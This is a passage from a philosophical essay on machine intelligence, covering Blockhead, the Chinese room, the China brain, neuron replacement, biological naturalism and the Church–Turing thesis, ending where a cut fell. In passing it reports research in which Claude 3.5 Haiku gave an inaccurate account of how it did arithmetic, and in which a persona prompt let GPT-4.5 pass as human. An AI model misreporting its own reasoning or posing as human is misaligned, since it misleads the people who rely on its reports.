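David Braddon-Mitchell and Frank Jackson suggest that Blockhead lacks flexibility. In a person, what happens on Monday changes the state that produces Tuesday's responses. Blockhead's responses were all stored from the start, and only the open sheet changes. Pelczar replies that the open sheet depends on everything that has happened to Blockhead, so its past shapes its future. He adds that you would still have a mind even if a demon had written every possible state of your brain in a notebook before you were born. He then imagines that your brain cannot move from one state to the next by itself, so the demon consults the notebook and moves it each time. He thinks you would still have all your beliefs. Others may feel that the thinking then belongs to whoever worked out what to write in the notebook, which was Block's complaint about the table.

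Another suggestion is that Blockhead cannot reason. Suppose you believe that the rooster is crowing, and that if it is crowing, the Sun is about to rise. You count as inferring that the Sun is about to rise only if that belief depends on the other two. Pelczar says Blockhead passes this test because its input–output states depend on one another exactly as yours do.

Blockhead still differs from people, however, because each step in its reasoning is a separate entry in the workbook. Someone could alter the one cell that leads to the conclusion about the Sun on a particular morning, and Blockhead would still draw it on every other morning. People make isolated slips too, but they use the same ability to reason from "if" statements in many different cases. Blockhead has no such shared ability, and this seems a better candidate than flexibility for what it lacks.

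Some critics say that an intelligent system must also avoid hopelessly inefficient searches. Jens Kipper argues that a system is intelligent to the extent that it relies on data compression, which means storing or sending the same information in less space. Pelczar answers that Blockhead's brain can be wasteful and badly designed without being mindless. Our own brains are surely less efficient than some we can imagine, and nobody would say that this makes us unintelligent.

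This deals well with efficiency for its own sake, but compression may also matter because it helps a system handle cases beyond the ones it has stored. To store many cases in a small space, a system has to exploit what they have in common, and it can then apply the same patterns to new cases. Blockhead never needs to find such patterns, because its workbook already covers every case. Whether Blockhead is intelligent then depends on whether solving a problem means producing the solution, which Blockhead can do whenever a person could, or working it out, which Blockhead never does.

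Pelczar also considers a case that seems to show that beliefs lie deep inside the brain. Suppose that some part of your brain is in one state whenever you believe a claim and in another whenever you disbelieve it. Surgeons switch its state and at the same moment rewire its connections, so that the switch has no effect on anything else. Pelczar argues that your belief hasn't changed. The state of that part matched your belief only while the part was connected in the usual way, just as a car's temperature gauge tracks the engine's temperature only while its sensor is attached. You couldn't report any change, because everything you are disposed to say remains the same. Even if it privately seemed to you that your belief had changed, introspection is sometimes wrong about beliefs. Mainstream functionalists can agree with most of this, since they also think a state counts as a belief partly because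 of its connections.

In his own version of the theory, Pelczar considers only how a brain's output cells depend on its input cells, whether or not the brain has a working body. Armstrong defined mental states as states apt to cause certain sorts of behaviour, and Pelczar objects that a brain has too many powers of this kind. If surgeons reconnected a sane man's brain to his body in a way that made him act insanely, his brain would have had the power to produce that behaviour all along, yet he was never insane. Lewis avoided this problem by asking what a brain state normally does in the person's population. But on his account, a completely paralysed person who was the only member of a population would have no beliefs, even with a brain exactly like yours. Pelczar extends his theory to consciousness with a separate argument in which a workbook replaces only the part of the brain that handles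 vision. That argument relies on his earlier conclusion that replacing wiring without changing inputs and outputs does not change a person's beliefs, so it is no stronger than his case about cognition.

The possibility argument can hold whether Pelczar or Block is right. If Pelczar is right, premise 2 is stronger than it needs to be, and a machine with any inner workings could be intelligent if it gave the right outputs. If Block is right, the inner workings have to be of a suitable kind, but he never argues that machines can't have them. He expects that if people ever build an intelligent machine, they will do it by giving it ways to learn and solve problems. The dispute matters more for how people should judge existing machines.

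### Turing tests with real programs

The first program to do well in such conversations was ELIZA, a tiny program that Joseph Weizenbaum published in 1966. One version played a psychiatrist by looking for key words. If someone typed "My father is afraid of everybody", it picked out "father", which ranked above "everybody", and asked what else came to mind about the person's father. In a 1991 contest at the Boston Computer Museum, five of ten judges mistook a version of ELIZA for a human. Block, who was a referee, admits that he and the others failed to enforce a rule against tricky questions, though most of the judges didn't know how to ask any. One judge who typed a sentence ending in "aren't you?" got a garbled reply because the program's rules for swapping "you" and "me" mishandled that phrase.

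ELIZA is a problem for the compactness reply because it shows that a small program can also produce replies without understanding them. It fits into about 200 lines of code, so nobody can dismiss it as an impossibly large table, but it doesn't understand what a father is any more than the table does.

Language models have since done far better. Jones and Bergen (2025), in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, ran a version with three parties, as in Turing's original. Each interrogator exchanged messages with a person and a program at the same time for five minutes, then said which was the person. Interrogators who could not tell the difference would pick the program half the time. The researchers registered their plans in advance and tested both undergraduates in San Diego and paid online participants.

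Some of the models got only basic instructions. Others also got a persona prompt, an instruction to act like a rather introverted young person who knew internet culture and used slang.

| Program | Instructions | How often interrogators picked it as the human |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | Persona | 73% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B | Persona | 56% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B | Basic | 38% |
| GPT-4.5 | Basic | 36% |
| ELIZA | None | 23% |
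| GPT-4o | Basic | 21% |

With the persona, GPT-4.5 seemed human more often than the real humans did. Even when it had only basic instructions, interrogators identified it correctly just 64% of the time. That met Turing's forecast of no more than 70%, though about 25 years later than he expected. Interrogators identified ELIZA and GPT-4o correctly more than 70% of the time.

The persona prompt doubled GPT-4.5's score by changing the model's manner, without teaching it anything about the world, so much of what the experiment measured was how human a program seemed. GPT-4o's score supports this reading, because GPT-4o can explain a proof or translate a poem, yet it did slightly worse than a sixty-year-old program that can do neither. A five-minute chat, much of it small talk, is also a far easier test than Levesque's unlimited questioning. These results are evidence against the view that machines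 could never pass for human in conversation, but they don't show how the machines did it.

### Steps inside a language model

Researchers can now partly examine what happens between a language model's input and its output. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, which Anthropic released in 2024. They built a more readable substitute for parts of the model, made of "features" that become active for particular things, such as Texas or a number ending in 6. They used this substitute to trace which features influenced which others, then tested the results by strengthening or weakening features in the original model.

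In one experiment, researchers asked a language model for the capital of the state containing Dallas. They found that features for Dallas led to features for Texas, which then helped to produce "Austin". When they replaced the Texas features with ones for California, the model answered "Sacramento". The model was therefore using the intermediate step, not just recalling a memorised answer, although the researchers also found a more direct route from Dallas to Austin.

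Simple sums are an especially good case because a language model could easily store all the answers. There are only 10,000 ways to add two numbers below 100, so we can't use the size of the table to rule out memorization. But when Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59, it used two routes at once. One estimated the total, and the other worked out the last digit, using what the researchers describe as lookup-table features for a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9. Together they gave 95. Some of the same features were also active in different settings, such as working out the year in which a journal published a particular volume.

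This is much closer to Levesque's Book B than to Book A. The model looks up small facts and combines them by a method that works for many sums, though it isn't the one schools teach. When the researchers asked the model how it got the answer, it described the school method of carrying the 1. This explanation was an output like any other, and in this case it was wrong.

The evidence covers a small number of tasks. The researchers say their method gave them a satisfying explanation for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and even those explanations left out part of what the model was doing. Other answers may well come straight from memory. But people doing mental arithmetic also use a mixture of stored facts and general methods, so finding some lookup inside a model is no reason to class it with Block's machine.

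## Does it matter what the machine is made of?

The second half of Premise 2 of the possibility argument is that a system's material does not make it intelligent. Someone could agree that a machine needs the right inner workings but insist that they have to happen in living tissue. The best-known arguments on the subject are thought experiments, and most concern consciousness or understanding. Only a few bear on whether a machine could solve problems.

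### Putnam's argument and the evidence for it

In the 1950s, some philosophers proposed that sensations are brain processes in the way that water is H₂O. Water is the same thing as H₂O, so nothing can be water without being H₂O. If pain is a particular brain process in this sense, a machine without that brain process cannot be in pain, however good its program.

The American philosopher Hilary Putnam replied in 1967 with an argument about animals. In outline, and as the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science presents it, the argument is:

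1. If pain is a particular brain state, every creature in pain is in that state.
2. Mammals, reptiles and molluscs can all be in pain.
3. Their brains differ so much that they very probably share no such state. (Mammals have a cortex, for example, and reptiles don't.)

So pain is very probably not a particular brain state. Putnam concluded that pain is multiply realisable and took it to be a functional state. If several kinds of nervous system can produce pain, perhaps something other than a nervous system could too.

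Putnam's argument needs more than a difference in materials, as Block points out in *Troubles with Functionalism* (1978). Wood, metal and glass can all have the same temperature, which is a single physical quantity, the average kinetic energy of the molecules. Putnam needs the stronger claim that things in the same functional state have no such quantity in common. Block's example is a vending machine that sells a Coke for ten cents. After one nickel, the machine is in a state in which a second nickel will produce a Coke. Block asks the reader to think of a physical property that every possible machine in that state would have and nothing else would, which is hard to do.

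Putnam called it "overwhelmingly probable" that some psychological states have different physical realisations in different creatures. More recently, the philosophers Thomas Polger and Lawrence Shapiro have doubted that the evidence is nearly that strong. They hold that multiple realisation occurs only when "relevantly the same function is performed in relevantly different ways". A steel corkscrew and an aluminium one of the same design do not qualify, because both metals do the job by being rigid.

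A famous experiment with ferrets shows how hard it is to meet this standard. Researchers redirected the animals' optic nerves to the part of the brain that normally handles hearing, and the ferrets could still see. It is doubtful that the function was the same, because the rewired ferrets saw much less well than normal ones. It is also doubtful that the tissue was relevantly different, since their hearing cortex had developed some of the anatomy of visual cortex.

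William Bechtel and Jennifer Mundale raised a similar worry about Putnam's animals in 1999. A human's pain and an octopus's pain count as the same state only if we describe them roughly, and if we describe their brains just as roughly, the brains may have as much in common as the pains do. A more detailed description would distinguish the brains, but it would probably distinguish the pains too.

These criticisms weaken Putnam's case from nature more than they weaken the case for machines. A chip that copied everything relevant about a neuron would be like the aluminium corkscrew, doing the same job in the same way. In *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism* (2025), the neuroscientist Anil Seth acknowledges that silicon could in principle qualify this way, though he doubts that any chip could match a neuron so closely.

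### The Chinese room

Searle's Chinese room, from 1980, is the best-known argument that running a program is not enough for a mind. Searle, who knows no Chinese, imagined himself alone in a room with a rule book in English. People outside pass in a story in Chinese, followed by questions about it. The book tells him which characters to pass back, identifying them only by shape. The rules are so good that his answers look like those of a native speaker, yet he doesn't understand a word of the story. Searle concluded that a computer does not understand Chinese just by running the same program, since it would have nothing he lacks.

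In later versions he gave the argument numbered premises, roughly as follows:

1. Programs are purely formal, which means that they specify what to do with symbols without regard to what the symbols mean.
2. Minds have contents. A thought about rice is about rice.
3. Handling symbols by formal rules is not enough to give them meaning.

So running a program is not enough to have a mind. The first two premises are fairly easy to accept, and the room is meant to support the third. The argument is about understanding. Searle stipulates that the room's answers are as good as a native speaker's, so the argument gives no reason to think the room would get anything wrong.

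According to the systems reply, the man is only one part of a larger system that also includes the book and his notes, and the whole system might understand Chinese even if the man does not. Searle answered that if the man memorised the book and did all the work in his head, the whole system would be inside him and he still wouldn't understand Chinese.

David Braddon-Mitchell and Frank Jackson, in *Four Challenges to Functionalism*, respond that one brain could contain two thinkers. They compare the case to a Macintosh that runs a copy of Microsoft Windows. The Macintosh's own operating system does all the calculations, but only Windows has information about which of its menus are open. Similarly, if you asked the man in Searle's example in English what the story was about, he would have no idea, but if you asked in Chinese, you would get a good answer. This reply seems right, because Searle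 needs to show that nothing in the man's head understands Chinese, and his example shows only that the man doesn't. But the Macintosh comparison doesn't show that the second thinker exists.

Because the room has no contact with anything except text, supporters of the robot reply suggest putting the computer inside a robot with cameras and limbs, so that the character for "rice" has some connection with rice. Searle answered that the cameras would only supply more symbols. If he sat inside the robot's head following the rules, he would not know that some of the symbols came from a camera or that others moved the robot's legs. He added that supporters of the reply give up the view he was attacking, because they accept that handling symbols is not enough.

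Braddon-Mitchell and Jackson agree with Searle about the original room. They think a system that responds only to sentences does not understand even the word "book", because it cannot respond to a book. But they think adding a robot would change this. In their version, a man named Tex sits in Dallas and follows rules that make a distant robot behave exactly like a Cantonese-speaking woman, whom they call Lin. Lin might believe she is entering Kowloon, even though Tex has never heard of it. Searle's answer is again weak because it concerns only what Tex knows.

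The third standard reply, the brain simulator reply, is that a program that copied the firing of every neuron in a Chinese speaker's brain would have to understand Chinese if the speaker does. In response, Searle imagined a man who opens and closes valves in a huge network of water pipes, with one connection for each synapse (the junction between two neurons). When a question comes in, the man turns the right valves and an answer comes out at the far end. Searle thought it obvious that neither the man nor the pipes understood anything. *Against Neural Chauvinism* (Cuda, 1985) quotes his explanation that such a program is "simulating the wrong things about the brain". In Searle's view, it copies the pattern of the firings but not the brain's power to cause mental states.

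This answer shows how much Searle's position depends on a claim about the causal powers of brains. He never said what those powers were, so a defender of machines can reasonably ask why the powers that matter for understanding should not belong to the pattern.

### A nation that acts as a brain

Block's example, which came up earlier as an army of people controlling a robot, is meant as a direct objection to functionalism. He first imagines a body like yours but with a hollow head. Inside the head, little men watch a panel of lights connected to the sensory nerves and press buttons connected to the motor nerves. A card on the wall shows the current state. One man's job might be to wait until the card shows G and light 17 comes on, then press button 191 and change the card to M. He carries out one row of a table like the one for the odd–even machine. Block then replaces the little men with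 the billion people of China, each with a two-way radio, and displays the state on satellites. For an hour, the nation and the body together have your functional organisation.

Later writers usually make each person act as a single neuron, as Braddon-Mitchell and Jackson do in a version with telephones. This would need about 100 billion people, far more than have ever lived at one time. But it would need far fewer people than having each person carry out one row, because a machine with only 30 on–off switches has more than a billion possible states.

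The example relies on a strong intuition that this nation has no conscious experience. Functionalism about consciousness implies that if you are in pain and the nation has the same organisation as you, the nation is in pain too. If it isn't, that kind of functionalism is false. Block admits that such intuitions are often wrong, so he treats the example as a reason for doubt rather than a proof.

Braddon-Mitchell and Jackson think the intuition comes from the system's size. A highly intelligent creature as small as a microbe, travelling through your brain, would see widely spaced objects exchanging simple signals for no apparent reason. It might well conclude, wrongly, that no intelligence could be present. They think we make the same mistake about the nation.

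Block anticipated part of this reply. He admits that a lump of grey tissue seems no more likely to have experiences than a crowd of little men. But he answers that we know our own brains can have experiences, so we have overwhelming reason to ignore how unlikely it seems. We have no such knowledge about the nation. Its behaviour doesn't help much either, because the body screams and winces as a result of its designers wanting it to imitate us. This is a good reason not to assume that the nation is conscious, but little reason to think that it isn't.

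Putnam had tried to exclude such cases by ruling that a creature that feels pain cannot consist of parts that could feel pain themselves. In reply, Block imagines a distant part of the universe where tiny people fly spaceships that behave exactly like our electrons and protons. If you settled there, the ships would gradually replace the ordinary matter in your body as you ate and breathed. Block thinks you would go on thinking and feeling as before, because the electrochemistry of your synapses would be the same. So even Block accepts that some changes of material make no difference, but he does not accept this for changes that affect how neurons work.

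Block does not think the nation's slowness is a serious objection either. We might meet intelligent beings whose conversations we could follow only with time-lapse photography, and it would be odd to call them mindless just because they are slow.

Braddon-Mitchell and Jackson note that even people who use the example against functionalism often grant that the nation has beliefs and desires, since the body acts to get what it seems to want. They doubt whether the nation feels anything.

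### Replacing neurons with chips

In a 1995 paper, Chalmers argued that the material does not matter even for consciousness. He imagined surgeons replacing a brain's neurons one at a time with silicon chips until no neurons remain. Each chip gives the same outputs as the neuron it replaces when given the same inputs. Zenon Pylyshyn had suggested much the same procedure in 1980.

The first part is about fading qualia, where qualia are the felt qualities of experience, such as how red looks. Because each chip does exactly what its neuron did, your behaviour never changes. If silicon could not support experience, yours would have to disappear at some point. It could vanish all at once, but it is hard to believe that a single neuron could make the difference between full consciousness and none. Or it could fade, so that halfway through you would look at a bright red shirt and have only a faint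 pinkish experience, while sincerely insisting that the red was as vivid as ever. You would be thinking rationally, yet be completely mistaken about your own experience. Chalmers found this possible in principle but very implausible, and concluded that your experience would not fade.

This leaves open the possibility that a silicon brain has experiences of a different kind, perhaps blue where yours are red. The dancing qualia argument addresses this case. In it, surgeons install a silicon copy of your visual system next to the original, with a switch that controls which one is connected to the rest of your brain. If the copy produced blue experiences, flipping the switch back and forth would make a red shirt turn blue and then red again. But because the two systems work identically, you would never notice or mention any change, which Chalmers found even harder to believe.

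Block objects that the argument begs the question. If experience depends on neurons, it would change during the operation, and identical behaviour would not show that it had stayed the same. Seth adds that people often fail to notice changes in what they see. But they usually miss such changes because their attention is elsewhere, and in Chalmers's case you could be staring at the shirt, waiting for its colour to change. Seth's point therefore makes it only somewhat less implausible that you would miss the change.

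A better objection challenges the assumption that each chip works exactly like its neuron. In *Nervous Systems, Functionalism, and Artificial Minds*, the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith (2023) doubts that the idea of a perfect functional duplicate makes sense. A chip might respond a millisecond late, or two signals might arrive slightly out of step. Functional similarity is always a matter of degree, and he expects the small differences to add up as the surgeons replace more neurons. The person's behaviour would then change in small ways, which would weaken the reason for thinking that their experience stays the same.

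Chalmers answered that neurons are noisy. A neuron does not respond exactly the same way each time, so a chip only has to respond within the range of responses the neuron might have given. Godfrey-Smith replies that neurons also change as a result of their own activity, so comparing single responses misses differences that build up over time.

Godfrey-Smith is right that Chalmers cannot simply assume perfect copies. But small differences matter much less for intelligence. Your brain has changed since last year by far more than a few milliseconds in timing, and you can still do algebra. Godfrey-Smith himself says that a computer might reproduce everything important, and that his objection only removes a reason for being sure of it. A much larger mismatch between chips and neurons could matter, and whether there is one would depend on how accurately engineers can model a neuron.

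### Rosa Cao on what neurons do

The philosopher Rosa Cao thinks the mismatch could be large, and her argument comes closest to addressing problem-solving ability. In *Multiple realizability and the spirit of functionalism* (2022), she accepts that what matters is how the processing is organised. But she expects that very few other materials could be organised like a brain, because the job a part has to do restricts what it can be made of.

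One of her examples is nitric oxide, a gas that neurons use for signalling. Most signals pass from one neuron to the next at a synapse, but nitric oxide diffuses through cell membranes and can affect any suitable cell nearby. A chip that replaced a neuron would have to detect the gas, or some substitute for it, in an enormous number of places. Neurons also use the same processes for several purposes. Seth cites research by Chaitanya Chintaluri and Tim Vogels suggesting that some neurons fire partly to prevent a build-up of harmful chemicals. An engineer who wanted to reproduce this function would have to copy some of the cell's chemistry as well as its signalling.

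Pelczar distinguishes Cao's view from Block's. Cao thinks biology matters because of what it does, and that perhaps nothing else can do it. Block thinks biology could matter even if something else did all the same things. Cao's view is therefore easier to test, because an engineer who built a working substitute for a neuron would refute part of it.

Cao also responds to the argument that problem-solving must be independent of material because "an answer is an answer". A chess program can display its move on a screen or announce it aloud, and the move is the same. Cao replies that the example shows only that the output can take many forms. The process that chose the move might still be possible in only one material. She adds that the form of the output doesn't matter because people can translate it into a move on the board.

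This is a fair correction, but chess programs do choose good moves on silicon. Cao is agnostic or even optimistic about reproducing very specific abilities under restricted conditions, and she counts some artificial neural networks as fairly successful examples. Her doubts are about reproducing the whole collection of states that make up an animal's mental life. If she is right, a machine might never be hungry or bored in quite the way we are. It could still be good at a great many tasks, unless general ability depends on having a mental life like ours, and she doesn't argue that it does.

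### Views that tie consciousness to life

Godfrey-Smith, Seth and Block make claims about consciousness that go beyond their criticisms of Chalmers. Seth calls his position biological naturalism, by which he means that only living systems can be conscious, though not necessarily all of them are.

In *Mind, Matter, and Metabolism*, Godfrey-Smith starts from the physics of cells. He describes the inside of a cell as a "molecular storm", in which water molecules strike each larger molecule trillions of times per second. A cell works by nudging this random motion in useful directions. Even bacteria sense their surroundings and respond in ways that keep them alive, and Godfrey-Smith regards this as the beginning of cognition. The philosopher Alex Rosenberg (2018) argues in *Can we make sense of subjective experience in metabolically situated cognitive processes?* that the account explains neither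 cognition nor experience.

In his 2023 talk, Godfrey-Smith proposes that experience depends on both the network of connections between cells in a nervous system and the system's large-scale electrical rhythms, such as the brain waves that doctors record from the scalp. His evidence includes an experiment in which Martyna Grabowska and colleagues showed fruit flies two objects that flickered at different rates. Flies usually prefer the larger object, and their brain activity matched its flicker. The researchers then trained the flies to associate the smaller object with reward by using light to activate a reward circuit in their brains. Afterwards, the flies were more likely to attend to the smaller object, and a faster rhythm in their brains synchronized with its flicker.

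The experiment links these rhythms to attention in flies, which are very unlike us. It doesn't show that experience depends on the rhythms, and nobody knows whether flies have experiences. Godfrey-Smith calls the connection between the rhythms and experience a conjecture. If he is right, a conscious machine would need different hardware from today's computers, but he thinks it might not have to be alive.

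Seth gives two main reasons for his view. The first is that a brain has no clear division between software and hardware. Programs can be moved between computers because computers are designed to correct tiny physical errors, which takes energy. Brains use very little energy, so Seth infers that if they compute at all, their computations probably cannot be separated from the tissue. He also mentions chips that Adrian Thompson produced by artificial evolution in the 1990s. Some worked only because of where their components lay relative to the power supply, and others depended on the temperature of the room, which led Thompson to test his chips in refrigerators.

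Thompson's chips show that a piece of hardware can depend on its physical details in ways nobody intended. But an engineer could usually design an ordinary circuit to do the same job, so the chips don't show that the job requires those details. Whether intelligence requires the physical details of brains is a similar question, and energy efficiency does not settle it.

Seth's second reason is that living things have to keep themselves going. Cells continually rebuild their own parts, and a computer does not. On his account, the brain constantly predicts the signals it gets from the world and the body, largely to keep the body alive, and emotions are its predictions about how well it is doing that. He concludes that experience may be inseparable from life. This might explain why human experience is so concerned with the body. The claim that nothing could have experiences without a body to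 maintain is stronger, and Seth himself says he is giving reasons for doubt, not a proof that conscious machines are impossible.

Seth is much less doubtful about intelligence. He writes that "nothing gets wet in a weather forecasting computer," but intelligence is mostly a matter of what a system does, so a sufficiently accurate simulation of it may be real intelligence. He allows that there may be some distinctively biological kinds of intelligence that no computer could simulate well enough. The biologist Michael Levin argues that such kinds exist, but Seth does not rely on this.

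In his latest paper on the question, *Can Only Meat Machines Be Conscious?* (2025), Block distinguishes the computational roles in a brain from the biological mechanisms that fill them, according to "Does consciousness require biology?", a post on the philosophy blog SelfAwarePatterns. Most scientific theories of consciousness cover only the roles, and Block argues that they neglect the possibility that the mechanisms are necessary too. An opponent could say that the mechanisms are just more computation on a smaller scale, but Block answers that at a small enough scale there is something that does not compute.

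That must be true at some level, since it is equally true of a laptop. It is hard to say why a mechanism at that level should matter for experience. In *Do Computers Have the Wrong "Substrate" for Consciousness?*, Eric Schwitzgebel complains that biological naturalists in general do not always make clear which property animals have and computers lack, or why it matters. He divides their views into two kinds and finds neither "entirely compelling".

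SelfAwarePatterns' *Biological computation and the nature of software* (2025) reports a compromise proposal that brains do compute, but in a way that mixes continuous and discrete steps and is partly shaped by energy needs. Biological naturalism has meanwhile gained a wider audience. *Only What Is Alive Can Be Conscious* (Gardels, 2026) reports that Seth's essay on the subject won the 2025 Berggruen prize. AI researchers seem less persuaded. Schwitzgebel's book *AI and Consciousness* cites a 2024 survey of 582 of them, in which 70% expected conscious AI by 2100. However, the dispute is about what consciousness requires, and their expertise is in building AI.

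### "As if" intelligence

Searle would not accept that solving problems makes a machine intelligent. People call a lawn thirsty when it looks as if it wanted water, although it has no desires. Searle thought that people usually called computers intelligent in the same way. Real intelligence, in his sense, requires thoughts that are about something, and he did not think a program could supply them. A pocket calculator, for example, only moves electric charges around, and people interpret the result as a sum.

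This is plausible for a calculator, whose display is of no use until someone reads it, but less plausible for a self-driving car. The car brakes for a pedestrian whether or not anybody interprets its signals, and the pedestrian is just as safe if the car has only "as if" knowledge that someone is there.

Searle applied the distinction to the dangers of AI in 2014, when he reviewed a book by Bostrom about machines more intelligent than people. He argued that computers have no real beliefs or desires, so it makes no sense to fear that they will decide to rise up against us. But a heat-seeking missile is dangerous to a pilot even though it has no real desire to hit the aircraft. Knowing how a machine behaves in pursuit of a goal is enough to predict what it will do. Searle's argument would be more reassuring if a lack of understanding caused machines to fail at difficult tasks, but he had given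 up that claim when he supposed that the answers from the Chinese room were perfect.

The possibility argument is about what a machine can do, so a machine with only "as if" intelligence in Searle's sense would still count. The distinction matters more for how people should treat such a machine. If Searle is right, a machine that tells a grieving widow it is sorry does not feel sorry, and its owner can switch it off with a clear conscience even if it begs them not to.

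## Can a computer carry out the processing that a brain does?

Premise 3 of the possibility argument is that a machine can do the processing that makes a brain intelligent. People usually have a digital computer in mind. Mathematicians worked out what digital computers can do in principle in the 1930s, before anyone had built one. Their work addressed a different question from whether a computer could carry out a brain's processing, though people often cite it as proof that one could.

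### Turing machines and the Church–Turing thesis

In 1936 Turing described an imaginary device, now called a Turing machine, that reads and writes symbols on a tape. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computation in Physical Systems* notes that it needs only a finite number of instructions. At each step the machine reads the symbol on one square. That symbol and the machine's current internal state determine what it writes there, whether it moves left or right, and which state it enters next. It is therefore much like the odd–even machine, except that it can write things down and come back to them.

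The tape lets a Turing machine do things the odd–even machine can't, such as checking whether a row of symbols contains as many 1s as 0s. The odd–even machine would have to keep a count that might grow to any size, which it can't do. A Turing machine can cross out a 1, look for a 0 to cross out, and repeat until it runs out of one or the other, and if nothing is left over, the numbers were equal.

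The Church–Turing thesis, named after Turing and the logician Alonzo Church, is that a Turing machine can carry out every "effective" method. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Church-Turing Thesis* (1997) gives four conditions for an effective method. The method consists of finitely many exact instructions, it produces the result in finitely many steps if nobody makes a mistake, a person could follow it with only pencil and paper, and following it takes no insight or ingenuity. Long division meets all four conditions. In 1936 a "computer" was a person who did such work for a living, and the thesis is about what these people could calculate with unlimited time and paper.

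The evidence for the Church-Turing thesis is good. Church and Turing defined computability in ways that looked very different, yet their definitions covered exactly the same functions, and so did later definitions by others. Turing thought that the thesis could not be proved mathematically, and described a closely related claim as "something between a theorem and a definition".

### The stronger claim about physical processes

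The Church–Turing thesis is about what a person can calculate by following written instructions, so it doesn't tell us whether a computer can reproduce what neurons do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that Church and Turing's arguments give no support to claims about physical systems in general. Searle overlooked this in 1992 when he wrote that the thesis trivially implies that a computer can simulate the brain's operations, though he denied that the simulation would understand anything. The philosopher Jack Copeland calls this mistake the Church–Turing fallacy, and *Computationalism Church Turing Thesis Church Turing Fallacy* suggests that the mathematician John von Neumann may have been the first to make it.

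The possibility argument needs a claim about physics. Copeland and Shagrir, in *Physical Computability Theses*, distinguish three:

| Thesis | Claim |
|---|---|
| Modest | A Turing machine can compute every function that any physical computing system computes. |
| Bold | A Turing machine can simulate every finite physical system to any specified degree of accuracy. |
| Super-bold | A Turing machine can settle every question about how a physical system behaves, including questions about its whole future, such as whether the solar system is stable. |

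The bold thesis is the relevant one, because a brain is a finite physical system whether or not it computes anything. Copeland and Shagrir conclude that nobody knows whether any of the three theses is true. But premise 3 depends only on a weaker claim, that a computer can simulate brains as accurately as intelligence requires.

This helps because most of the known threats to the bold thesis have little to do with brains. One is a hypothetical computer near a huge rotating black hole, arranged so that an endless calculation fits into an hour of an observer's time. Another comes from the mathematicians Marian Pour-El and Ian Richards, who proved in 1981 that the wave equation can turn a computable starting state into behaviour that no Turing machine could compute. The philosopher Itamar Pitowsky replied that such an intricate starting state would hardly arise in nature, and that physicists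 never achieve more than a few decimal digits of accuracy.

Randomness could matter more, because Church proved in 1940 that no Turing machine can compute an infinite sequence that is genuinely random. If some events in neurons are random, no program could predict them all. However, a copy of a brain does not have to predict them as long as it has random events of its own with the same frequencies. Engineers can supply those by connecting a computer to a source of physical noise.

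### Chalmers's emulation argument

Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, argues from the possibility of copying a brain to the conclusion that human-level AI will exist:

1. The human brain is a machine.
2. We will have the capacity to emulate this machine (before long).
3. If we emulate this machine, there will be AI.

The argument from brain emulation concludes that, if there are no defeaters, there will be AI before long, meaning within centuries. To emulate a brain is to simulate its internal processes in enough detail to reproduce its approximate patterns of behaviour. A defeater is anything that stops people from using the capacity to emulate a brain once they have it, such as a nuclear war or a decision not to use it.

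Chalmers bases his first premise on biology. Every organ of the body appears to be a complex system of parts that interact according to laws, and he sees no reason to make an exception for the brain. Although he is a dualist about experience, he finds little evidence that behaviour is affected by non-physical processes that no machine could copy.

He gives two reasons for the second premise. The first is that computers can simulate microscopic physical processes as closely as we like, and so can simulate anything made of them. This claim is close to the bold thesis, so it is just as unproved. Even if it is true, simulating every atom in a brain might take a bigger computer than anyone could ever build. The second reason is that scientists keep getting better at understanding and simulating biological systems, with no obvious limit. This reason is logically weaker, but it bears more directly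 on what people will manage to do. The possibility argument doesn't need the words "before long", so it could still hold even if emulation took thousands of years.

Chalmers gets the third premise mostly from definitions. An emulation reproduces human behaviour, and for the purposes of this argument he measures intelligence by behaviour. Anyone who agrees with Block about lookup tables will object to that measure but has less reason to object to the premise, because an emulation copies the brain's internal processes as well as its outputs.

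### The argument from Gödel's theorem

In 1961, the British philosopher J. R. Lucas published the best-known attempt to prove that no computer could match a human mind. His argument relies on a theorem that the logician Kurt Gödel proved in 1931. Penrose later developed the argument.

Gödel's theorem is about systems of axioms and rules for proving statements. Suppose that such a system is strong enough for ordinary arithmetic, that a machine could check its proofs, and that it is consistent, meaning that it never proves both a statement and its denial. Then there is a true statement of arithmetic that the system cannot prove. Gödel showed how to construct one that amounts to "This system cannot prove this statement". If the system proved it, the system would contradict itself. So a consistent system cannot prove it, which makes the statement true.

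Lucas's argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Suppose that a machine, M, can prove exactly the same arithmetic as some human mathematician.
2. If M is consistent, there is a true statement, G, that M cannot prove.
3. The mathematician can see that G is true.

So the mathematician can do something that M cannot, which contradicts the assumption. The same reasoning applies to any machine, so no machine can match the mathematician.

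The problem is in step 3. Gödel's reasoning shows only that G is true *if* M is consistent, and M can prove this too. To conclude that G is true, the mathematician must also know that M is consistent. Since M proves exactly what the mathematician proves, this means knowing that their own reasoning is free of contradictions, and nobody knows this about any human being. The logician Gottlob Frege spent years deriving arithmetic from axioms he took to be laws of logic, and in 1902 Bertrand Russell found a contradiction in them. The mathematician might also not know which machine M is. Its description could be billions of lines long, and without it the mathematician could not write down G.

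The philosopher C. H. Whiteley made fun of the argument with the sentence "Lucas cannot consistently assert this sentence." Everyone else can see that the sentence is true, but Lucas cannot say so without contradicting himself. Nobody would conclude from this that the rest of us have a mental power he lacks.

Turing had answered a version of the objection in 1950. He noted that people had stated without proof that the human intellect has no such limits. He added that we give wrong answers too often ourselves to take much pleasure in a machine's failure. Someone who finds a question that one machine gets wrong has not shown that all machines fail, since another machine might answer it correctly.

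Penrose replies that mathematicians' errors are slips they can correct, and that their reasoning at its best is sound. He concludes that something in the brain is not computable. Copeland and Shagrir call his conjecture "highly controversial". If he is right, no ordinary computer could fully emulate a brain, although Chalmers notes that engineers might still build a machine that uses the same quantum processes. Even for an ordinary computer, the limit might matter very little in practice, because statements like G hardly ever come up in medicine, engineering or most of mathematics.

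### Continuous and noisy brains

A digital computer jumps between separate states, while the voltage across a neuron's membrane varies smoothly. Turing accepted that this difference is real, and added that a small error in information about the size of an impulse reaching a neuron might make a large difference to the impulse that leaves it.

Computers deal with smooth change by taking small steps. Modellers often describe a neuron with an equation called "leaky integrate-and-fire", which in its simplest form is

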